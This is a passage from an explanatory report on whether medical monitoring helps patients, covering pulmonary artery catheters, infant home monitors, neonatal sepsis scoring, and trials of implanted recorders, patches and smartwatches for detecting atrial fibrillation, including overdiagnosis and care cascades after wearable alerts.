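The first warnings came from observational studies. In 1987, a review of patient records linked the catheter to more deaths after heart attacks, and an editorial called for a moratorium. But as *Cardiac Output Assessed by Invasive and Minimally Invasive Techniques* points out, the review did not adjust for how ill the patients were, and doctors may have used catheters on the sickest. A 1996 study that tried to adjust for such differences also found higher mortality.

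Randomised trials of the pulmonary artery catheter followed in the 2000s, and *Characteristics of pulmonary artery catheter use in multicenter ICUs in Japan* reports that none found a survival benefit. *Pulmonary artery catheters or central venous catheters for cardiac surgery* reports that American use peaked at 1.2 million catheters in 2001, then fell by about 90% in several kinds of care over the next 15 years. It also says the catheter may cause harm when doctors misdiagnose or overdiagnose abnormal readings and intervene unnecessarily. This is a plausible reason the extra information did not help, but the trials' survival results do not prove it.

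Heart surgeons and anaesthetists still use the catheter widely, and good trials in their patients are lacking. *Year in Review 2025* covers a Korean study of 61,405 heart surgery patients in which those with a catheter had 19% lower odds of dying within a year. The benefit appeared only in hospitals that did few such operations. The study was observational, so it has the same weakness as the early studies that found harm.

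### Home monitors for babies

Home breathing monitors were based on a theory about sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. Doctors thought that pauses in breathing and a slow heartbeat preceded these deaths, so an alarm might give parents time to act.

The CHIME study monitored 1,079 babies at home for a total of 718,358 hours, recording pauses in breathing and slow heartbeats. *A perspective on SIDS pathogenesis* reports that these events were fairly common even in healthy babies born at term. Only premature babies had them more often, and only until about 43 weeks after conception. SIDS in premature babies peaks later than that, so the monitors were mostly detecting something other than the start of a sudden death.

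*Home Cardiorespiratory Monitoring in Infants at Risk for Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* advises against using monitors to prevent SIDS. It cites research on 180,017 babies, of whom 163 had confirmed breathing pauses and 503 died of SIDS. Only five were in both groups. By those figures, a baby with breathing pauses was about eleven times as likely as average to die of SIDS, but monitoring every such baby would still have missed 498 of the 503 deaths.

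Home infant monitoring is a weaker precedent for unnecessary interventions than fetal monitoring, because the evidence covers alarms and deaths but not the tests or hospital visits that alarms caused. Companies still sell monitors to parents, and accuracy remains a problem. *The Accuracy of a Commercial Wearable Neonatal Home‐Monitoring Device* tested one on a mannequin. The device worked well when the chest moved strongly, but correctly detected only 3% of events at the shallowest setting.

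### A monitor that seems to have saved lives

Premature babies are prone to sepsis, and the early signs are subtle. In the hours or days before doctors diagnose it, the heart rate often varies less than usual and briefly slows. In *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring*, Moorman, Carlo and colleagues (2011) tested a monitor that uses these changes to estimate how a baby's risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours compares with the average.

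Between 2004 and 2010, researchers randomised 3,003 babies with birth weights under 1,500 grams in nine intensive care units. The monitor ran for every baby, but staff could see the score for only half. The researchers told staff that a rising score should prompt them to examine the baby and consider blood tests, but did not require any action.

Of the babies whose scores staff could see, 8.1% died, compared with 10.2% of the others. That is one life saved for every 48 babies monitored. Confirmed sepsis was equally common in both groups, but among the babies who had it, 10.0% died within 30 days of their first episode when staff could see the score, compared with 16.1% when they could not.

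With the monitor, staff also took about 10% more blood cultures (laboratory tests for bacteria in the blood), and babies spent 5% more days on antibiotics, though the increase in antibiotics could easily have been due to chance. If both differences are real, saving one life meant roughly 20 extra blood cultures and 34 extra days of antibiotics across the 48 babies. Some of those tests and treatments were surely unnecessary for the babies who had them, but few doctors would reject that trade-off.

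The mortality result is less certain than it looks. The trial's main outcome, days alive and off a ventilator, did not improve significantly (95.9 days compared with 93.6). Deaths were a secondary outcome, and the confidence interval for the reduction ran from 1% to 39%. Two of the researchers, including Moorman, held shares in the monitor's manufacturer.

It is also uncertain how the monitor saved lives. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, a later account by the trial's researchers, says it worked as intended, by saving babies with sepsis. The original paper was more cautious, saying that nobody could know when each infection began, so the researchers could not test directly whether staff had treated sepsis earlier.

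### When does monitoring help?

These cases suggest that a monitor helps when there is an effective response to what it detects. Antibiotics can cure sepsis if doctors give them early enough. By contrast, doctors treated patients to improve their pulmonary artery catheter readings, but this did not reduce deaths. Parents could respond to a home monitor's alarm, but the alarm rarely had anything to do with SIDS.

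Fetal monitoring shows that monitoring can fail even when an effective intervention exists. Delivering a baby who is short of oxygen can save its life, but the trace is bad at identifying which babies need it, and a caesarean is major surgery. In the neonatal trial, a false alarm might lead only to an examination and a blood test, and sepsis was common, affecting about a quarter of the babies at some point. In the LOOP trial of implanted heart recorders, having an effective drug was also not enough to make monitoring succeed.

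Four technologies are too few to establish a rule, and doctors may remember the failures better than the monitors that worked. The history better supports the narrower argument that trials should come before widespread use. Fetal monitoring became routine before trials and remains so despite decades of disappointing evidence. Doctors did largely give up the pulmonary artery catheter, but it took more than thirty years, and by then they had less invasive ways to measure blood flow.

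### Where the comparison with present AI fails

Some of the harm in these cases came from the equipment. Continuous fetal monitoring makes it hard for a woman to move around during labour, and a pulmonary artery catheter can cause rare but catastrophic complications. Software that reads an existing medical record has neither problem, and can cause harm only through what people do, or fail to do, because of it.

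In the fetal trials, the alternative to the machine was trained staff who listened to the baby's heart every few minutes. A person with a smartwatch usually has nobody checking their heart, so even a mediocre monitor could find something that would otherwise go unnoticed. There is often more time to check a smartwatch alert as well. Apple's blood pressure notification leads to a week of home measurements, while an obstetrician looking at an alarming trace may have to decide within minutes whether to operate.

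Other differences make AI-based surveillance look riskier. Fetal monitors and catheters were used on patients already in hospital, while millions of healthy people wear smartwatches, so a larger share of alerts will be false. The precedents could therefore understate the number of unnecessary interventions.

Even the neonatal trial is an imperfect precedent for AI alerts, because its monitor displayed a score at the bedside without sending alerts, and staff decided when to act on it. Alerts that interrupted staff whenever the score crossed a threshold might have saved more babies, or they might have led to many more blood tests and staff might have learned to ignore them.

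## Does continuous heart monitoring find disease that did not need treating?

Continuous heart monitoring almost certainly finds disease that did not need treating, at least for atrial fibrillation, the condition for which researchers have tested it most thoroughly. Implanted recorders and smartwatches find two to four times as many cases as ordinary care does, and doctors give most of those patients anticoagulants. It is much less clear that finding the extra cases prevents strokes, but the trials do not rule out a modest benefit. Most of the trials did not test AI.

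### Why a silent episode may be less dangerous

In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting fully, so blood can pool there and clot. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation* (Wu and Hao, 2026) cites population studies in which people with atrial fibrillation had four to five times the usual risk of stroke, and trials in which anticoagulants cut that risk by 60% to 70%.

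Most patients in that older research got their diagnosis from an ordinary ECG, often after noticing symptoms. A clinic ECG lasts only seconds, so it mainly detects atrial fibrillation in people whose hearts are often out of rhythm. A recorder that runs for three years can detect a single six-minute episode that the person never felt. Cardiologists call cases that only a device has found "subclinical" or "device-detected" atrial fibrillation.

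Studies using continuous monitoring have generally found that people who spend little time in atrial fibrillation have fewer strokes than people who spend more time in it. Doctors usually decide whether a patient with atrial fibrillation needs an anticoagulant by using the CHA2DS2-VASc score, which adds up points for risk factors such as age, high blood pressure, diabetes and earlier strokes, but not for time spent in atrial fibrillation. Wu and Hao point out that this assumes patients with the same score have much the same risk, whether their hearts are out of rhythm for minutes or for months.

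Brief episodes may not be harmless, however. In one study that Wu and Hao describe, strokes did not consistently follow episodes of atrial fibrillation. The irregular rhythm may therefore be partly a sign of diseased heart muscle that promotes clots, in which case even a short episode could be a warning. Short episodes can also lead to longer ones. In another study, nearly half of the people whose irregular rhythms lasted less than 30 seconds went on to have atrial fibrillation that exceeded 30 seconds.

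Treating the wrong people does harm because an anticoagulant can cause bleeding even in patients who would never have had a stroke. Suppose the drug prevents 65% of strokes and causes eight extra major bleeds a year for every 1,000 people who take it. If 4% of them would otherwise have a stroke each year, the drug prevents 26 strokes. If only 1% would, it prevents six or seven, which is fewer than the bleeds it causes. Some patients would still accept that exchange, because a stroke often leaves lasting disability while doctors can treat many major bleeds, but the net benefit would be small.

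### What the LOOP trial found

LOOP, the Danish trial of implanted recorders, is the best test of what happens when doctors monitor people's hearts for years. Its 6,004 participants had high blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure or a previous stroke, but no known atrial fibrillation. The investigators randomly assigned 1,501 to have a recorder and 4,503 to usual care. The recorders ran for a median of 39 months, and staff reviewed any abnormal rhythms daily. If a recorder detected atrial fibrillation lasting at least six minutes, the investigators recommended an anticoagulant but did not require it.

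Doctors nearly always followed the recommendation. *Selected Advances in the Anti-arrhythmic Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (Reiffel, 2024) reports that 93% of people whose recorders found atrial fibrillation started an anticoagulant. The table combines Reiffel's figures with the raw counts in *Opportunistic and systematic screening for atrial fibrillation in adults* (Mansour, Hussein and Foda, 2026) to show outcomes per 1,000 people in each group over a little more than five years.

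| Outcome | With a recorder | With usual care | Difference | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation diagnosed | 318 | 122 | 196 more | No (p < 0.0001) |
| Anticoagulant started | 296 | 131 | 165 more | No (p < 0.001) |
| Stroke, or a clot blocking an artery elsewhere (embolism) | 45 | 56 | 11 fewer | Yes (p = 0.11) |
| Major bleeding | 43 | 35 | 8 more | Yes (p = 0.11) |

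A p value of 0.11 means that if the recorders made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. Researchers usually want that figure below one in twenty.

The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events in the two groups, was 0.80 for stroke or embolism (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.05), a 20% reduction with monitoring. In the table's terms, the recorders could plausibly have prevented about 22 strokes or embolisms per 1,000 people, or caused about three. LOOP therefore left open whether monitoring prevents strokes. Svennberg and Braunschweig (2021), in *Screening for atrial fibrillation*, note that the investigators had designed the trial to detect a 35% reduction. Many doctors would consider a 20% reduction worthwhile, but the trial was too small to confirm one.

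Svennberg and Braunschweig say that doctors found atrial fibrillation in about four times as many people in the usual-care group as expected, possibly because joining the trial had taught participants about the condition and prompted them to get checked. If so, the comparison understates what recorders would do for people who know nothing about atrial fibrillation.

About three in five of the atrial fibrillation diagnoses in the recorder group (196 of 318) were cases that usual care would not have found during the trial. That is probably an upper limit on overdiagnosis, since some of those people would have developed symptoms later. In a drug trial that Reiffel describes, nearly 9% of people with device-detected episodes developed clinically recognised atrial fibrillation each year. At that rate, more than a third would do so within five years.

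LOOP's recorders used fixed rules, not machine learning, to detect abnormal rhythms. The result still matters for AI, because a more accurate algorithm would find the same brief episodes, and doctors would be just as unsure whether to treat them.

### Slow heart rhythms and extra pacemakers

The recorders also picked up abnormally slow heart rhythms, which LOOP was not studying. Diederichsen, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and Prognostic Significance of Bradyarrhythmias in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*, used the trial's data to study what followed. Doctors diagnosed a slow rhythm in 20.8% of the recorder group and 3.8% of the usual-care group. Of the 312 people diagnosed in the recorder group, 249 had no symptoms from the slow rhythm.

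In the recorder group, 4.5% received a pacemaker, an implanted device that makes the heart beat when its own signals fail, compared with 2.9% under usual care. That is about 15 more for every 1,000 people. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the relative increase ran from 14% to 106%. Yet the recorder group did not clearly benefit. Fainting affected 2.2% of the recorder group and 2.7% of the usual-care group, and sudden death from heart disease affected 1.2% and 1.1%. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

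Doctors gave pacemakers to only 67 of the 312 people with slow rhythms in the recorder group. Thirty-five of those 67 had high-grade heart block, in which few or none of the heart's electrical signals reach its lower chambers. That can be dangerous even in someone who feels well. But only 48% of the 67 definitely had symptoms, compared with 66% of those who got pacemakers in the usual-care group.

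Diederichsen and colleagues planned this analysis after the trial, and only 67 people in LOOP died suddenly from heart disease. The data are compatible with both a one-third reduction in such deaths and a large increase. Some of the extra pacemakers were probably unnecessary, but the trial cannot show how many.

### Do anticoagulants help people with device-detected episodes?

LOOP tested recorders and treatment together. Two other trials tested the treatment alone. They enrolled people whose implanted pacemakers, defibrillators or recorders had already found brief episodes, and randomly assigned them to take an anticoagulant or not. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug.

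The first, NOAH-AFNET 6, compared the anticoagulant edoxaban with a placebo in 2,536 people aged 65 or over. About half of those on the placebo also took aspirin. Participants' longest episodes typically lasted about three hours. The trial ended early, after a median of 21 months, because of safety concerns and because edoxaban seemed unlikely to work. Reiffel reports that about 0.9% of the edoxaban group had a stroke each year, compared with 1.1% of the placebo group, a difference that could be due to chance. Major bleeding was about twice as common with edoxaban (2.1% versus 1.0% a year).

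The second trial, ARTESiA, was larger and longer. It compared another anticoagulant, apixaban, with aspirin in 4,012 people whose episodes had lasted between six minutes and 24 hours, and followed them for an average of three and a half years. Each year, 0.78% of those on apixaban had a stroke or embolism, compared with 1.24% of those on aspirin. This is strong evidence that apixaban reduced the risk, by an estimated 37% (p = 0.007). While taking the drugs, 1.71% of people on apixaban had major bleeding each year, compared with 0.94% of those on aspirin.

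If 1,000 people like those in ARTESiA took apixaban instead of aspirin for a year, about five fewer would have a stroke or embolism and about eight more would have a major bleed. Five patients on apixaban and eight on aspirin died of bleeding, so the extra bleeds did not clearly lead to more deaths. The increase in major bleeding also looks smaller when researchers count everyone they randomised, including people who had stopped taking the drug. Modi, in the protocol for a British screening trial called SAFER, gives the increase as 36%, whereas the figures for people still on treatment imply 80%.

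Reiffel concludes that LOOP, NOAH-AFNET 6 and ARTESiA offer little support for giving anticoagulants to such patients, because the reductions in stroke were small and the extra bleeding offset them. This understates the evidence from ARTESiA, which showed that apixaban prevents strokes. Whether five fewer strokes are worth eight more bleeds depends on how severe each would be and what the patient fears most. But he is right that the risk of stroke without anticoagulants was low. It was around 1% a year in both drug trials, below the rate among people on aspirin in the older trials of clinically recognised atrial fibrillation.

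The evidence for a compromise, treating only people with longer episodes, is weaker than one might expect. Wu and Hao report that in ARTESiA, neither the number of episodes nor the length of the longest one predicted who would have a stroke or who would benefit from apixaban. In NOAH-AFNET 6, there was also no sign that edoxaban worked better in people with more atrial fibrillation. However, ARTESiA excluded anyone with an episode longer than 24 hours, so its results don't cover the people who probably have most to gain.

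The drug trials also suggest that the 11 fewer strokes and embolisms in LOOP were partly luck. For every 1,000 people with recorders, 165 more started an anticoagulant than under usual care. If those 165 people took it for four years on average, with the same benefits and harms as in ARTESiA, there would be about three fewer strokes or embolisms and five more major bleeds per 1,000 people screened. This estimate is rough, and LOOP's participants may have had more to gain, since about a quarter had already had a stroke or a similar event, compared with 9% in ARTESiA.

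This may also be why screening trials keep producing uncertain results. Investigators would need roughly 90,000 people in each group to reliably detect a fall from 56 to 53 events per 1,000 people. A trial the size of LOOP is too small to distinguish that benefit from no benefit.

### Does less monitoring find more serious disease?

The more closely doctors monitor people, the more atrial fibrillation they find. Mansour and colleagues reviewed nine screening trials with about 94,000 participants in total. In one, checking older patients' pulses during ordinary visits raised the share diagnosed by 0.6 percentage points. Handheld ECGs raised it by 2.8 points in another, repeated ECG monitoring by 5.9 points in a third, and LOOP's recorders by 19.6 points. The trials differed in length and in whom they enrolled, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Mansour and colleagues found no consistent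 reduction in strokes or deaths.

Svennberg and Braunschweig argue that less monitoring may be better. Svennberg led STROKESTOP, a Swedish trial in which participants recorded their heart rhythm with a handheld ECG twice a day for two weeks. Each person was recorded for about 14 minutes in total, compared with more than three years in LOOP. STROKESTOP found atrial fibrillation in only 3% of participants, but someone who has it during one of a few short recordings probably has a lot of it. Brief monitoring might therefore find the people who most need treatment and miss many of those who don't.

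STROKESTOP had the most encouraging result of the large trials, but it was marginal. The investigators randomly assigned 28,768 people aged 75 or 76 to be invited to screening or not, and followed them for a median of 6.9 years. The invited group had 4% fewer events on a combined measure of stroke, embolism, major bleeding and death from any cause. Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Clinical outcomes in systematic screening for atrial fibrillation* gives the p value as 0.045, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The investigators had added deaths and major bleeding to the measure because strokes were becoming less common in Sweden, so the result does not show that screening prevented strokes.

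Only 51% of those invited took part, which would have diluted any benefit. Participants had 24% fewer strokes caused by clots than the control group. But people who accepted the invitation were healthier and better off than those who did not, so they would probably have had fewer strokes even without screening. STROKESTOP also offered anticoagulants to people who already knew they had atrial fibrillation but were not taking them. Some of the benefit may have come from treating these patients rather than from finding new cases.

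Two later trials used adhesive patches that record the heart continuously for 14 days. One, GUARD-AF, ran at 149 primary care sites in the United States. *Effect of Screening for Undiagnosed Atrial Fibrillation on Stroke Prevention* reports that enrolment began in December 2019. The American College of Cardiology's summary, *GUARD-AF* (2024), reports that the COVID-19 pandemic ended the trial early, with 11,905 people aged 70 or over, and that screening did not reduce strokes or change the rate of bleeding. Because the trial stopped early, it could easily have missed a small benefit.

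AMALFI tested whether screening for atrial fibrillation could work by post. Researchers searched the electronic records of 27 British general practices for older people at moderate to high risk of stroke, then randomly assigned 5,040 of them, aged 78 on average, to receive either usual care or a heart-monitoring patch in the mail. ACC's *AMALFI* (2025) describes the gains in diagnosis and anticoagulant use as modest. In *Remote Screening for Asymptomatic Atrial Fibrillation*, Wijesurendra, Pessoa-Amorim and colleagues say they set out to measure these long-term gains because screening can prevent strokes only if more people get treated. AMALFI had too few participants to show whether strokes fell.

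### The Apple Watch trial

None of those trials tested a device worn on the wrist, which is how most people now encounter AI-based health surveillance. The handheld ECG recorded only when someone used it, and the patches sent no alerts while people wore them, although software can help technicians read the recordings afterwards. The table compares these trials with LOOP and with EQUAL, a Dutch trial of the Apple Watch.

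| Trial | People | Monitoring | Did software raise alerts during monitoring? | What the trial could not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | 6,004 | Implanted recorder for about three years | Yes, using fixed rules | Whether a 20% fall in strokes was real |
| STROKESTOP | 28,768 | Handheld ECG twice a day for two weeks | No | Whether screening itself prevented strokes |
| GUARD-AF | 11,905 | Patch for 14 days | No | Whether there was a small effect on strokes |
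| AMALFI | 5,040 | Patch for 14 days, sent by post | No | Whether extra treatment prevented strokes |
| EQUAL | 437 | Apple Watch for six months | Yes, in the watch | Any effect on strokes |

*Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues, 2026) reports on EQUAL, which enrolled people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke. Half wore an Apple Watch for at least 12 hours a day. They used it to record a 30-second ECG when it notified them of an irregular pulse or when they had symptoms. Nurses reviewed each ECG within 24 hours and discussed suspicious ones with a cardiologist.

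After six months, doctors had diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the usual-care group. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that 57% of the cases in the watch group had caused no symptoms, whereas every patient diagnosed under usual care had symptoms. Cardiologists confirmed the diagnosis in only 20 of the 37 people with at least one ECG that initially looked like atrial fibrillation.

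All patients with a confirmed diagnosis started an anticoagulant, but EQUAL was far too small and short to show whether that helped them. Each group had two serious cardiovascular events. Slightly fewer people in the watch group visited an emergency department (5.9% compared with 8.3%), but the difference could be due to chance. Apple lent the watches, and two of the researchers received travel grants from the company.

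A rough calculation shows that EQUAL could have revealed little about strokes. The watch led to 73 extra diagnoses per 1,000 people. If anticoagulants helped those patients as much as they helped patients in ARTESiA, a year of treatment would prevent about one stroke or embolism for every 3,000 people wearing a watch. The benefit could be larger if watches tend to find more serious cases.

Smartwatches may miss short episodes of atrial fibrillation. The Find-AF 2 Watch trial tested two smartwatches on people who had recently had a stroke. Uhe (2026), in *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*, reports that how much atrial fibrillation the watches caught depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long people wore the watch. Missing short episodes might prevent overdiagnosis in a healthy person, but it is more worrying in someone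 who has just had a stroke, when doctors are searching for the cause.

Heartline is the trial that could best answer the question for smartwatches. It involves more than 34,000 older adults, according to TCTMD. Its sponsor, Johnson & Johnson, explains in *Can an Apple Watch reduce the likelihood of suffering a stroke?* that the trial combines the watch's irregular rhythm notifications with an app that encourages people to look after their hearts. Even a clear fall in strokes would therefore not prove that the notifications were responsible. The investigators planned to present the results at the American College of Cardiology's meeting in late March 2026, but no published account of them has turned up.

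### How sceptics and proponents read the trials

Sceptics see this pattern as overdiagnosis. The devices find more atrial fibrillation and doctors prescribe more anticoagulants, but the number of strokes hardly changes. In the LOOP trial, monitored participants also received more pacemakers, with no clear benefit. Sceptics put the burden of proof on those who want to monitor healthy people, because the drugs and operations carry known risks.

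Proponents reply that the trials were too small or too short to detect a benefit of realistic size. T. Jared Bunch, a University of Utah cardiologist on Heartline's executive committee, told TCTMD that watches were extremely valuable for people over 65 with conditions such as high blood pressure or diabetes. He expected doctors to be able to improve such patients' health and survival, since about 10% of the watch group in EQUAL received a diagnosis within six months.

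The proponents are right about the size of the trials, since an inconclusive result is not evidence of no effect. ARTESiA also shows that anticoagulants prevent some strokes in people with device-detected episodes. But Bunch infers better survival from more diagnoses, and LOOP failed to confirm that inference. If the benefit is as small as ARTESiA implies, a larger trial might detect it, but doctors might still be unsure whether it justifies the bleeding.

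The benefit of screening may depend on who is screened. If a drug prevents the same share of strokes in everyone, people at higher risk of stroke gain more from it, although many of them also bleed more easily. ACC's expert overview *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that people aged 65 to 74 might benefit more than the very old, because they are less likely to bleed and would live longer with the disability from a stroke. This is plausible but untested, since LOOP, STROKESTOP and GUARD-AF all enrolled people aged 70 or over. In NOAH-AFNET 6, patients with high stroke risk scores (CHA2DS2-VASc) did not clearly benefit more than those with lower scores, although the trial had few strokes to compare.

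Doctors' prescribing decisions also affect how much harm monitoring does. According to European guidelines from 2020, there was not enough evidence to justify routine anticoagulants for device-detected episodes. Even so, Reiffel cites three recorder studies from before LOOP in which 26% to 66% of patients with newly found episodes started an anticoagulant. He suspects that many physicians already believed they should treat these episodes like ordinary atrial fibrillation. Doctors could prevent some overtreatment by prescribing more selectively. But withholding a drug is harder once a patient knows about the diagnosis, and the trials have not yet shown which patients can safely go without one.

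### What guidelines recommend

Guidelines disagree about screening. Michiel Winter, the senior investigator of EQUAL, told TCTMD that the European guideline recommends it for everyone aged 75 or over, and for people aged 65 or over who have a risk factor for stroke. He said the guideline does not specify how to screen, so doctors often don't do it. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on preventive care, considers the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against screening. Mansour and colleagues say that several guidelines support checking people aged 65 or over when they visit a doctor for another reason, but that support for screening whole populations is not universal.

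Some of the newest research will not settle the disagreement, because it measures diagnoses. UCSF's *Can AI Boost A-Fib Detection and Diagnose Over Standard Monitoring?* (2026) announces a randomised trial of a home blood pressure monitor that also detects atrial fibrillation. The trial aims to shorten the time to diagnosis in people with high blood pressure. The device may well do that without preventing any strokes.

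The British SAFER trial will be more informative. It is the largest randomised trial of atrial fibrillation screening so far, and results are expected in 2028 (NIHR Cambridge BRC, *Cambridge-led study becomes largest randomised atrial fibrillation screening trial ever undertaken*, 2025). It is testing whether screening reduces strokes (Mant, Dymond and Williams, *SAFER*, 2026). But participants use a handheld ECG at intervals, as in STROKESTOP. If SAFER succeeds, it will support occasional checks, and doctors will still need a separate trial to know whether a watch that monitors people all day does more good than harm.

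## What happens after a consumer device raises an alert?

Alerts from consumer devices often lead to doctor's visits and further tests, but only a minority of these patients get a new diagnosis. Researchers call the chain of visits, tests and treatments that follows an unexpected finding a care cascade. It is hard to tell how much of the cascade the device causes. Most studies have followed only device owners, many of whom had symptoms or known heart disease that might have taken them to a doctor anyway. In a small randomised trial of heart patients, those who used a smartwatch had fewer hospital admissions.

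### The Apple Heart Study

Stanford researchers began the Apple Heart Study in November 2017, with funding from Apple, to test whether the Apple Watch's pulse sensor could detect atrial fibrillation. The watch checked each participant's pulse from time to time and sent a notification only after several readings in a row looked irregular. The wearer could then book a video consultation with a study doctor (Stanford Medicine, 2019), and the researchers mailed them an ECG patch to wear for up to a week.

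Only 2,161 of the 419,297 participants (0.52%) received a notification. The table shows what happened to them during the study, using figures from MedTech Dive and the *2021 ISHNE/ HRS/ EHRA/ APHRS collaborative statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management*, a joint statement by four heart rhythm societies.

| Stage | People | Share of those notified |
|---|---|---|
| Received a notification | 2,161 | 100% |
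| Had a video consultation with a study doctor | 945 | 44% |
| Received a patch in the post | 658 | 30% |
| Wore the patch and provided usable data | 450 | 21% |
| Had atrial fibrillation while wearing it | 153 | 7% |

The researchers excluded some of the people notified because they already had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm. This group made up 18% of those who started a study visit after a notification, according to *Clinical evaluation and diagnostic yield following evaluation of abnormal pulse* (Wyatt, Poole and colleagues, 2020). But more than half of the people notified never had the consultation.

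The patch showed atrial fibrillation in 34% of those who wore it. Some of the other 66% may still have received correct notifications, because atrial fibrillation comes and goes and people started wearing the patch about two weeks after the notification. When the watch detected another irregular pulse while the patch was on, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time. That figure probably overstates the accuracy of first notifications, since people with frequent atrial fibrillation are the most likely to trigger a second one. The share of first notifications that were correct is probably between 34% and 84%.

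Stanford presented the low overall notification rate, 0.52%, as reassuring for anyone worried that the watch would alarm healthy people. But the rate was 3.2% among participants aged 65 or over. Even at the overall rate, more than 500,000 out of 100 million wearers would be notified.

In a survey of people who had received a notification, 76% said they had contacted a doctor, either the study's or another. Mintu Turakhia, one of the study's senior authors, took this as a sign that alerts can get people more involved in their health care. A sceptic would see it as the start of a care cascade. Wyatt and colleagues note that 57% sought care outside the study, and that doctors recommended more tests to 36% of those who did, or about one in five of the people notified. The study did not report which tests they had, and because it had no comparison group, it can't show how many would have had tests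 anyway.

It is also unclear how many people started an anticoagulant because of a notification. The European Society of Cardiology's programme lists a talk on this question, *Prescription of oral anticoagulation after an irregular pulse notification*, for 29 August 2026. The talk uses data from the Apple Heart Study, and its results do not seem to be public yet.

Few watch users may end up taking an anticoagulant after an alert for atrial fibrillation. Researchers at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center studied about 1,800 patients, including people who had linked an Apple Watch to their medical record. According to techyes' *Apple watch heart rhythm detection benefit*, most of the watch users had too low a risk of stroke to be candidates for an anticoagulant, even if they had atrial fibrillation.

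That could change if doctors start to treat people at lower risk. In August 2026, the European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced that anticoagulants reduced adverse clinical outcomes by 69% over two years in SINGLE-AF, a randomised trial in people with atrial fibrillation and an intermediate risk of stroke. If guidelines change to reflect this result, more watch wearers with a confirmed diagnosis will qualify for treatment. It is unclear whether they would benefit as much, because the benefit for device-detected episodes in ARTESiA was small.

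### What doctors did when patients came in

Wyatt and colleagues searched doctors' notes at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, for the words "Apple Watch" in the four months after Apple released the irregular pulse feature to the public. They found 264 patients who had come in about an abnormal pulse that the watch had picked up.

Nearly three-quarters of these patients (192) had at least one test. Sixty percent had a standard ECG, 39% wore a portable heart monitor, 24% had a chest X-ray and 23% had an ultrasound scan of the heart. Of those who went to the emergency department, 71% had blood tests and 62% had a chest X-ray, compared with 13% to 18% of those who went to a family doctor or cardiologist.

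Doctors newly diagnosed a heart rhythm problem that they could act on in 30 of the 264 patients (11%), including 13 with atrial fibrillation. Only 41 patients' notes explicitly mentioned an automatic alert, and six of those patients received a diagnosis. Patients without such a note may have had an alert that the doctor did not record, or may have checked their own pulse with the watch. Doctors worry most about alerts in people without symptoms. Only 15 patients had a documented alert and no symptoms, and one of them received a diagnosis.

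The low yield may reflect a high rate of false positives, as Wyatt and colleagues suggest, but 58 of the patients already had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. If the watch detected it in them, the alert was correct even though the visit produced nothing new. Apple did not intend the feature for people with known atrial fibrillation or for anyone under 22, yet these two groups together made up up to 31% of the patients. Some of this cascade therefore came from use that Apple had advised against.

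Two-thirds of the patients had symptoms such as palpitations or dizziness and might have sought help even without a watch. The review had no comparison group, so its count of tests is an upper limit on how many the watch caused in these patients. However, 53 of the 87 people without symptoms also had tests, and they would have had less obvious reason to be tested without a watch.

### People who already have atrial fibrillation

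Two studies did compare people who used wearables with people who did not. Both enrolled patients who already had atrial fibrillation.

*Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* (Wang, Nielsen and colleagues, 2021) compared 125 wearable users at the University of Utah with 500 non-users of similar age, health, wealth and previous treatment. Over the next 90 days, 17.6% of the users had an ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop an irregular heart rhythm, compared with 7.4% of the non-users. The two groups made about the same number of phone calls to the clinic and had almost the same average pulse (75 and 76 beats per minute).

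Pulse rate is a poor measure of whether an ablation worked, since the procedure aims to reduce episodes of atrial fibrillation and the symptoms they cause. The pulse-rate result therefore doesn't show that the ten extra ablations per 100 wearable users had no benefit. The way the researchers chose their starting dates could also explain part of the gap in ablations. For users, the 90 days began when a doctor first mentioned the wearable in a note, which is more likely when a patient brings in recordings of a troublesome rhythm or is already discussing an ablation with the doctor. For non-users, the 90 days began at any visit that involved atrial fibrillation.

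A smaller study, *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (2024), combined a survey with nine months of medical records for 172 patients, 83 of whom used a wearable. The users had more ECGs, heart ultrasounds and ablations than similar non-users, and sent more messages to their doctors. They were more preoccupied with their symptoms and more worried about their treatment. When the device notified them of an irregular rhythm, about one in five users felt anxious, and a similar proportion always contacted their doctor.

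This supports the worry about patient anxiety that physicians expressed in the AMA survey. But anxious people may be more likely to buy a device that watches their heart, and matching patients on their medical records does little to remove that difference. It is also unclear whether the patients who called their doctors needed to, according to UNC School of Medicine. Lindsey Rosman, the UNC researcher who led the study, wants randomised trials to find out.

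One such trial has since had a more favourable result. It randomly assigned 168 people having their first ablation for atrial fibrillation to ordinary follow-up or follow-up with an Apple Watch. The American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026) reports that the watch group had 54% fewer unplanned hospital admissions over the year (95% confidence interval 18% to 75%). Doctors also found more recurrences of atrial fibrillation in that group, and found them sooner.

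More detection therefore does not necessarily lead to more hospital care. A patient with palpitations who can send a recording to the clinic may not need to go to hospital for a diagnosis, and doctors may be able to treat a recurrence before it becomes an emergency. Either would explain the result, but the trial did not establish which mattered.

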